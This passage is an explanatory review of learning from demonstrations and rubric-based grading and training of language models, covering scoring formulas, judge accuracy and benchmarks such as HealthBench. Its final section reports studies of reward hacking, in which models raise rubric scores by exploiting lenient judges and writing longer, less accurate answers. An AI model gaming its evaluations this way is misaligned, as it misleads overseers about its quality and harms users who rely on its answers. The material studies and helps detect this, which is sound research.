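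Their proof uses a construction that we can work through for ℓ = 3. Each input is a point in a cube, with three whole-number coordinates from 1 to 50, so there are 125,000 inputs. The possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. For each input, a coin flip picks 1 or 2 as the main answer, which is always acceptable. There are also three secret numbers from 1 to 50, one for each coordinate. Any other answer is acceptable unless the coordinate with that number equals its secret number. For example, answer 3 is wrong wherever the third coordinate equals the third secret number.

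Suppose the demonstrator always shows the main answer. The demonstrations then contain no information about the secret numbers. At an input the learner hasn't seen, answer 1 is wrong if the main answer is 2 and the first coordinate matches the first secret number, which has probability 1/2 × 1/50 = 1%. Answer 2 is also wrong 1% of the time, and answer 3 is wrong 2% of the time. To bring the average error down to 0.5%, the learner must have seen at least half of the inputs, which takes at least 62,500 demonstrations. The exponent arises because a cube of side n has n³ inputs and the error at unseen inputs is 1/(2n).

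With verdicts, the learner can pick random inputs and ask whether answer 3 is acceptable for each. One input in 50 gets a no, so the learner finds the third secret number after about 50 verdicts on average. It can then give answer 3 wherever the third coordinate doesn't match that number and answer 1 elsewhere, with an expected error of 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/50, or 0.02%.

This is a worst case, and some equally complex lists need only about 1/ε demonstrations. The bound is also of little use for open-ended tasks. A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable write-ups, which makes ℓ, and therefore the exponent, enormous. Joshi and colleagues' logarithmic bound doesn't depend on the number of acceptable answers, but it requires a finite list of candidates.

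### Returning several answers

A learner needs fewer demonstrations if it may return k answers and succeeds whenever at least one is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues adapt their method to this case by multiplying weights by k + 1 instead of doubling them. With N candidates, the learner then makes at most log N to the base k + 1 mistakes. For a million candidates, returning 15 answers per question instead of one lowers the limit from 19 mistakes to 4.

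That result requires a demonstrator who is always right. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, find a larger benefit from returning multiple answers when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. Guessing is right 50% of the time. To get within one percentage point of the demonstrator, a learner that returns one answer has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that may return two answers can return both, so it needs no demonstrations.

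Allowing the learner to return two or more answers provably reduces the number of examples needed in the worst case from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is. Returning k answers also divides the term that depends on the number of candidates by log k. This second reduction can disappear if the learner must match the demonstrator under every candidate at once.

These results assume that someone picks the best of the k answers. In the example, a user who receives both a and b still doesn't know which is right. Returning several answers therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed only by giving a checker more work, and Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much an imperfect checker would worsen the results.

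### Answering and judging

A supervisor has to judge other people's and models' answers, which is harder than giving an acceptable answer. In the example with the strict and lenient candidates, the hedging method always answers 0, which is right under both. But if another model answers 1, the supervisor can't tell whether to accept it, even after a million demonstrations of 0. The supervisor would need just one label saying whether 1 is acceptable.

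Learning theory has long recognized that a learner shown only acceptable items will never see a counterexample if its guess at the acceptable set is too large, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply this to a detector that must decide whether a model ever produces false statements. They prove that if the detector learns only from true statements, it can't succeed for most collections of candidate truths. If it also sees false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection.

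The positive result is weaker than it sounds because the detector eventually sees a label for every possible statement and may take any amount of time to reach the right conclusion. The negative result is more informative because it holds even for a detector with unlimited time and error-free training data.

One reference answer per task is therefore weak evidence about which other answers are wrong. A grader that treats every other answer as wrong will reject good ones, as the school's first checker did. A grader that accepts answers resembling the reference may approve bad ones, and more references of the same kind won't necessarily expose the problem. A few verdicts on plausible wrong answers could be more useful than many more references.

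A verdict that an answer is wrong may rule out only that answer among millions, so a learner that gets only verdicts may be wrong about the same question many times. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that sees one demonstration and also gets a verdict on its own answer. Developers can often provide both, for example when they have a reference solution to a programming task and a set of tests. But if a checker approves a wrong answer, a learner that trusts it may discard the true relation.

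### When no single relation fits the data

Most of these guarantees assume that one true relation underlies all the examples. Pour and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A learner repeatedly faces the same question, with three possible answers. In a third of the rounds, only answer 1 is acceptable, and in the rest, answers 2 and 3 are both acceptable. The demonstrator picks evenly among the acceptable answers, so each answer appears a third of the time.

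The learner should avoid answer 1, which is wrong in two thirds of the rounds, while answers 2 and 3 are each wrong in only one third. But the demonstrations would look the same if 2 or 3 were the answer to avoid. Whatever the learner does, in at least one of these three cases it gives the bad answer at least a third of the time. It therefore makes an extra mistake in at least 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the rounds on average, or about 1,000 extra mistakes in 9,000 rounds.

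Pour and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this with demonstrations alone. For the same three-answer problem, a learner that sees the full set of acceptable answers in each round is expected to make fewer than two extra mistakes, however many rounds there are. With a demonstration and a verdict in each round, a learner's average number of extra mistakes per round can shrink towards zero. Even then, the best single answer is wrong in a third of the rounds.

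Training data can have this structure when they come from people with different standards. The hedging method still works if the demonstrations satisfy everyone, because its limit on mistakes holds for every candidate that accepts all the demonstrations. For example, if the exams office and the students' union both accept all the training timetables, the learner will make at most log₂ N mistakes by either standard. But if the timetables include 1212, which the union rejects, the learner will drop the union's relation, and the limit will hold only for the office's.

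## Grading open-ended answers with rubrics

Writing down what makes an answer good can help, because a set of good answers doesn't show a supervisor which other answers to accept. Suppose someone who takes medicine for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. There are thousands of acceptable replies, too many to list in an answer key, but a doctor can write a short list of criteria for judging any reply.

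Teachers have long marked essays with such lists, or rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A judge makes one overall assessment with a holistic rubric, scores each of several qualities separately with an analytic rubric, and answers yes-or-no questions with an atomic rubric. Atomic rubrics are most like a checker, because the judge only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion.

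### How marks become a score

HealthBench is a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each of its criteria has a text and a number of points, which can be negative, and a judge marks it as met or not met. A rubric of this kind for the ibuprofen question might be:

- +5: explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure
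- +3: suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor
- +2: names paracetamol as an alternative
- −4: makes an unsupported claim

One way to turn the marks into a score is to give points for avoiding faults as well as for meeting positive criteria. Write wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and let mⱼ be 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. Then

score = Σ |wⱼ| mⱼ / Σ |wⱼ|.

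The rubric has a maximum of 14 points. Answer A explains the risk, suggests asking a pharmacist and makes no unsupported claim, so it scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14 = 12/14, or 0.86. Answer B meets all three positive criteria but claims, without support, that a few days of ibuprofen never do any harm, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71.

### A pass mark accepts many different answers

With a pass mark of 0.7, the rubric defines an acceptance relation in which R(x) is the set of answers that score at least 0.7. An answer without the fault passes if it explains the risk and meets at least one of the other two positive criteria. An answer with the fault passes only if it meets all three. So four of the 16 possible patterns of marks pass, and many differently worded answers fit each pattern.

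Answer B passes because its merits make up for its fault. This is reasonable when a fault is minor, such as a missing detail, but a doctor might want to reject answer B whatever else it contains.

A larger penalty can achieve this. If the fault subtracted 5 points, an answer with it could score at most 10/15, or 0.67. But if the doctor later added two more criteria worth 5 points each, an answer with the fault could score 20/25, or 0.8, and pass again. A veto is more reliable because it rejects any answer with the fault, regardless of the score.

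Vetoes make the judge's mistakes more harmful, though. If a judge wrongly sees a particular fault in 5% of good answers, a veto for that fault rejects those 5%. With ten such vetoes and independent mistakes, the rubric would reject about 40% of good answers. It therefore makes sense to reserve vetoes for serious faults that a judge can recognise reliably.

### Two ways to count the same marks

Many rubrics subtract points for faults instead of giving points for avoiding them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, divide the net points by the sum of the positive weights:

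net score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ (positive wⱼ).

Here zⱼ is 1 if criterion j is true of the answer, so for a fault, zⱼ is 1 if the answer commits it. Answer A now scores 8/10 = 0.8 and answer B scores (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

If P is the sum of the positive weights and N is the total of the penalties, the two scores are related by

score = (P × net score + N) / (P + N).

P and N are the same for every answer to one question, so both formulas rank those answers in the same order. But the formulas need different pass marks. A score of 0.7 corresponds to a net score of 0.58, so a doctor who switched formulas and kept 0.7 would start to reject answer B.

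The choice of formula can even change which of two models has the higher average over several questions. Suppose model X gives answer A and model Y gives answer B. A second question has six criteria worth one point each and no penalties. X meets three of them and Y meets four. With the first formula, X averages 0.68 and Y averages 0.69. With net scores, X averages 0.65 and Y averages 0.63. The ranking changes because Y leads by 0.17 on the second question under both formulas, while X's lead on the ibuprofen question is 0.2 with net scores but only 0.14 with the first formula.

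### Who writes the criteria

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians helped build HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Some criteria apply to one conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were specific to one conversation and 30% described content to avoid. The median summary was graded on 12 criteria.

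ClinConsensus is a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, which 141 physicians wrote and reviewed. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria. To set a pass mark, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the pass mark is 10.

The physicians' own answers met a median of 9 criteria, so at least half fell short of the pass mark. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the mark as a reference point for coverage, not a threshold for clinical safety. Any ten of the 30 criteria are enough to pass, and there are about 30 million ways to choose them. An answer can also lose only one criterion for giving dangerous advice. Zheng and colleagues leave heavier penalties for future work.

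Zheng and colleagues' score gives no credit below the pass mark of ten criteria, then rises in equal steps from 1/21 for ten to 1 for all 30. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 17.8% to 32.9%. They see this gap as evidence that averages reward scattered partial correctness. But a model that met exactly 15 criteria, or 50%, in every case would always pass and still score only 6/21, or 29%. A gap of about 20 points is therefore weak evidence of how often a model fell below the pass mark.

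The models also met more criteria than the physicians, whose answers met 34%. This isn't good evidence that the models give better advice, because GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers while people graded the physicians'. A long answer can also meet more criteria by mentioning more things.

### How well judge models mark

HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's marks with 60,896 marks from physicians. They used macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two, so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 if half the criteria are met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* closely reproduced this result, getting 0.707 on a sample.

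No judge could have matched every physician, since physicians sometimes disagree. The comparison also covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 marks criteria specific to one conversation, which made up most of those applied to Google's summaries.

The wording of a criterion affects how consistently judges apply it. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for an answer about ice. One requires the answer to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding. The other requires "a scientifically accurate explanation", so the judge has to know which explanation is accurate. Four judge models agreed with a reference judge more often when the criteria contained the needed facts. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for those criteria and 0.61 for the others.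 Only 59 criteria lacked the needed facts, but all four judges showed the same pattern.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also compared five judge models with people on 100 marks. Agreement ranged from 75% to 86%, and the judges made different kinds of mistake. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly marked 25 criteria as met and none as unmet, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly marked one as met and 13 as unmet. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore counted 37 more criteria as met on the same answers. A pass mark that suits one judge may be far too easy or too hard with another. True agreement may be lower than reported, because the people saw the models' marks before deciding.

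### From a score to a training reward

Developers often train on rubric scores with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a judge scores each one. The training algorithm then computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes answers A and B and two worse answers, C and D, which score 8/14 and 6/14. The mean score of the four answers is 9/14, and the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Both scoring formulas give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between them.

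Answer B has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely despite its unsupported claim. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that every word of an answer receives the same advantage, whichever criteria earned the points. The update therefore reinforces B's false reassurance along with its good advice. A veto that set B's reward to zero would prevent this.

Using the score as the reward also favors some acceptable answers over others. If the reward were 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, A and B would both have an advantage of 1, and training would treat all acceptable answers alike. But the model would learn nothing from a group in which every answer passed or every answer failed.

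### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubric training in medicine and science. They had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 questions in each field, basing each rubric on a reference answer. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the judge's scores.

They tried two ways of producing the score. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula combined the marks, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The second method did best overall. Compared with training on ratings that the judge gave without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

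The same judge model, GPT-4o mini, graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. This can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers.

A further experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, shows where the improvement came from:

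| Information given to the judge in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last, and turning that answer into a rubric accounts for the rest. The model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics, provided the model was given a good answer before writing them.

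The weights made little difference. In a related test, the score was 38.8% with rubrics that had no importance labels and 37.2% with the full rubrics. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls did not help because a model's mistakes are hard to predict without expert knowledge.

A rubric based on one reference answer can be as narrow as an answer key. One such rubric, for a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, gives 5 of its 23 points for recommending about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours, the dose in the reference answer. An answer that recommends another safe dose loses those points but can still score 18/23, or 0.78, by meeting the other criteria. Letting other points make up for the lost ones is useful in this case, but it would also let an answer with an unsafe dose pass with the same score.

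### Vague questions and invented references

Some questions are too open for a precise rubric. If a user asks a model to "explain machine learning", there are too many good explanations to list what each should contain, so the rubric's writer has to use vague criteria such as "gives a clear explanation", which judges apply inconsistently. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that judges disagreed on 12.1% of marks for the most closed quarter of questions and 17.6% for the most open quarter.

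Narrowing the question can introduce details the user never supplied. One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A model given no further guidance rewrote the question to ask for the upper limit "according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline", which the user had never mentioned. The rubric then required the answer to give the guideline's figure as 916 nanograms per decilitre and cite the guideline. Other rewrites referred to a glossary or a complaint email that nobody had supplied.

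When a question depends on a document that the model doesn't have and the judge can't check, the rubric tends to reward a refusal to answer. All four sampled answers to the testosterone question tried to help, and each failed all six criteria. Because their scores were equal, every answer had an advantage of zero, and the model learned nothing from the question.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method, QUBRIC, first collects the main points from several strong models' answers. It then writes a scenario that contains the facts needed to reach one or two of those points. In the new version of the testosterone question, a sports doctor sees a powerlifter's result of 1,450 and has to decide what to investigate. Ten of the 13 criteria for this question distinguished between the sampled answers. One of those ten required the answer to rule out natural causes.

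They trained a model on such questions and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests:

| Training | Score on difficult requests |
|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 |
| Rubrics for scenarios written without the main points | 73.6 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 |

Training on rubrics for the original questions made the model worse. QUBRIC improved it, though the model's score on a test of following exact formatting instructions fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

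The method works partly by removing the difficulty that rubrics are meant to handle. The original question may have had many good answers with different content, but the instructions call for rewriting it so that the chosen points, however they are worded, are the only valid core answer. The ArenaHard result suggests that training on narrower questions can still help with open ones.

### Criteria drawn from research

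A model that writes a rubric from memory may list only general qualities such as clarity. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead have a model search for facts, requirements and common mistakes and turn them into criteria. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with different rubrics. Its score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, rose from 69.9 before training to 73.2 with the rubrics supplied with the training data and 73.7 with rubrics that GPT-5 had researched. Rubrics that Gemini had researched gave a clearer advantage on GPQA, where the model scored 57.3, compared with 54.3 with the supplied rubrics.

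These differences could come from rubric length as well as research, since GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24 criteria and the supplied ones nine. The best length also depends on the task. In a separate test with rubrics that the trained model wrote itself, 40 to 50 criteria gave the best results on research tasks, while five to eight worked best on exam questions in science and other academic subjects.

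The model's own rubrics became more exact when it repeated the cycle of writing rubrics and training on them. The share containing a numerical threshold rose from 3.8% in the first round to 41.7% in the second. A judge can easily check a number, but if the number is wrong, the rubric will penalise correct answers.

### Criteria that change during training

As a model improves, all its answers may start to meet a criterion. That criterion then adds the same amount to every score, which cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean score. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace only these criteria. They tested this on video scripts, where one request can lead to many good plots.

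In one case, all eight sampled scripts contained the required elements of a ghost story. A new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. In one script, the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained, so the script scored zero. Another script explained all the clues and kept full marks.

Replacement criteria that targeted faults raised the average score the most, from 71.98 with fixed rubrics to 75.80. Replacements that described desirable qualities raised it to 73.96. Tian and colleagues suggest that a criterion about a fault leaves the writer free to fix it in different ways, which suits tasks with many acceptable answers. The final test used 12 fixed measures, so the gain doesn't come from changing the test. Human raters preferred the new scripts in 38 of 60 comparisons and the scripts from fixed rubrics in 13.

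Revising a rubric during training does not by itself guarantee better results. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that do this, and both did slightly worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues make exhausted criteria stricter and also ease criteria that no answer meets, for example by accepting partial progress. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 61.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for fixed rubrics. The method also trains the model to shift the word choices in its unaided answers towards those it would make if it were shown the unmet criteria and a better answer, so the adjusted criteria may not account for all of the gain.

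Both methods change the acceptance relation during training, so a score of 0.7 may mean something different at the end than at the start. A developer who wants to know whether the model has improved needs a separate rubric that stays fixed.

### Comparing answers in pairs

It can be easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a judge model list the differences between two answers, write weighted criteria about those differences, and compare the answers on each criterion. The judge gives a value v from −2, if the first answer is much worse, to +2, if it is much better. The result is

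preference = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

For the ibuprofen answers, the judge might give claim support a weight of 5 and completeness a weight of 3. If A is much better supported (+2) and B is slightly more complete (−1), the preference for A is (5 × 2 − 3 × 1)/8, or about 0.9.

On four benchmarks that test whether a judge prefers the right answer, the pairwise method averaged 89.4%. The same system averaged 86.1% when it graded each answer separately, and the best conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single number without stating criteria, averaged 84.3%. The advantage was smaller in training, where models trained with the three methods averaged 71.3, 69.4 and 68.4 respectively on five other benchmarks. Nearly three quarters of the gain over the conventional reward model came from one of those five.

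A judge can prefer one answer to another even when both are unacceptable, such as when both recommend a dangerous dose. Jia and colleagues therefore add separate checks for requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a known correct result. These checks can reject an answer outright or add and subtract points, and the training formula uses points. The method has no pass mark for requirements that only a judge can assess.

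Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, compared several kinds of rubric under the same conditions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and role-play, used the same model to compute all the rewards, and averaged the scores of three other judges:

| Training reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for the whole task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
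| A fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Pairwise criteria | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The four earlier kinds of rubric differed by less than half a point on writing, and all four made role-play worse. EvoRS can also change how the judge scores each criterion and how the scores combine, for instance by replacing a general quality rating with a deduction for a particular fault. When Li and colleagues let it change only the criteria, its role-play score fell to 61.2. When they used its final scoring system from the start of training, the score was 60.6, so the timing of the changes mattered too.

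Li and colleagues designed EvoRS and ran its rivals themselves, so the comparison may favour it. But the losses on role-play don't depend on EvoRS. Li and colleagues think the models learned whatever the rewards emphasised and neglected what the rewards didn't measure.

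## Training against a rubric until score and quality separate

A model in training can raise its rubric score without giving better answers, either because the judge awards points that an answer hasn't earned or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. The ibuprofen rubric, for instance, gives five points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. A careless judge may award them to an answer that mentions only "side effects". Another answer may deserve every point and still be bad because it puts the warning after three pages of general advice about headaches, which none of the rubric's four criteria penalises.

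In the first case the judge misapplies the standard, and in the second the rubric leaves out part of it. If we could measure true quality on the same scale as the score, the gap between them would split into two parts:

score − quality = (score − correctly marked score) + (correctly marked score − quality).

A better judge can shrink only the first part. Shrinking the second takes a better rubric.

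Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a model's score without improving its answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as training that increases the bias while quality stays level or falls. But a developer can't tell from a single bias term whether to replace the judge or rewrite the rubric. A Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), measured judge errors and rubric flaws separately.

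### How much new credit is undeserved

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked answers against the same criteria but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical marks and 76% of science marks. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

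Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked which criteria the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. For criterion k, let Nₖ be 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and let Jₖ be 1 if all three panel models say that the answer does not meet the criterion. With weights wₖ, and adding up over 300 test questions,

exploitation rate = Σ wₖNₖJₖ / Σ wₖNₖ.

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The results were:

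| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The exploitation rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes if the model earns fewer new credits fairly. For example, if the model first earns 61 new credits fairly and 39 unfairly, the rate is 39%. If it later earns 21 fairly and still 39 unfairly, the rate is 65%. The panel's scores suggest that something like this happened. With the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stopped rising and ended at 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same increase in the exploitation rate, so the problem was not confined to the smallest model.

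The panel can also be wrong. Measured against marks from medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81, compared with 80 for the strong training judge and 75 to 76 for the weak one. The panel is clearly better than the weak judge but not the strong one, so some of the credits it rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved, which would inflate the rate. The rate also leaves out any undeserved credit that even one panel member accepted, which lowers it.

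The results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics came from outside the study. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from these scores is about 19%.

### What the judges got wrong

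Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 of the credits. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the mistakes into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left out the required support.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

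The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same for both and changed little during training. GPT-5.4, one of the panel members, described each mistake and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions, so the exact shares depend on those two models' judgments. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should prevent many mistakes of the first kind, but a judge could still read too much into an answer.

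### Correct marking can still favour worse answers

The most important result comes from the medical run with the strong judge, where Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. In 432 cases neither comparison ended in a tie, and in 304 of those the panel chose the trained model when it had the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't.

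Without the rubric, the graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' emphasis on inclusion is a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can go wrong. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria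 it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the same period. Longer answers made more claims and so more false ones, though the proportion of false claims was almost uncorrelated with the number of inclusion criteria an answer met. The model seems to have written more without making errors at a higher rate, but a patient who reads more false claims has more chances to act on one. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rubrics with more avoidance criteria would have prevented the decline.

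The overall rating fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

### Could the graders simply dislike long answers?

The graders without a rubric were still told to mark down padding and repetition, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Such graders will tend to prefer the untrained model, so the drop in conciseness is weak evidence of a general decline. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the graders' preferences, because the number of false claims also rose when Mahmoud and colleagues counted them separately.

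The preference was much weaker on HealthBench's questions. Leaving out ties, the graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 407 of 718 questions, or 57%, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The effects may be smaller because the answers grew less on these questions, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. This seems likelier than the explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues, who link them to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. These graders never saw those rubrics, and the model had not trained on them.

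*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides an independent test using criteria written by physicians. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and graded it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which cover, for instance, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The grader was another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

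The same paper asked two judge models, without a rubric, to choose between the trained and untrained models' answers in four fields. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

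Rubric training does not always make answers worse. Both judges rated writing as better after training and medical answers as worse. They disagreed about the science answers, which had become more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated these as better and GPT-5.6-luna rated them as worse, apparently because they differed on whether the extra material justified the length. Both verdicts could be reasonable, since two scientists could disagree in the same way.

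*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also questions whether missing criteria are the main cause. A tighter length limit made the medical answers 42% shorter but left the score on the consensus criteria at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The paper attributes it to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by meeting easier criteria. The score rose from 26.0 to 34.9 when the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, were put into groups and an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn its points.

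Missing criteria also matter. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion raised the score to 34.2. The new criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The paper's full method, which also rewrites each group and names a condition that voids it, scored 36.8 without the added criterion and 43.1 with it. Even 43.1 is well below the untrained model's 54.1.

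### Limiting the damage from judge errors

The most direct way to reduce undeserved credit is to use a stronger judge, but stronger judges cost more. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 20 times that of GPT-4o mini. During training, the judge has to grade every sampled answer at every step, so many developers use a cheap one and look for other ways to limit its mistakes.

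One way is to stop training before the mistakes take over. The weak judge's own score is no help, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead use the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, have it write ten answers to each test question, and compute the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in view (ℓ_with) and once without it (ℓ_without). The signal is the average of

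ℓ_without − ℓ_with.

This is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model's unaided answers become more like those it writes with the rubric in view. The answers written with the rubric are a good target. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, and never scored the unaided answers above 0.38.

With the weak judge, both the signal and the panel's score peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or fell. Their peaks were at most 100 steps apart in all four runs. In medicine, across three model sizes, a developer who stopped at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for one who followed the weak judge. The signal is therefore accurate, though by this measure stopping late did little harm.

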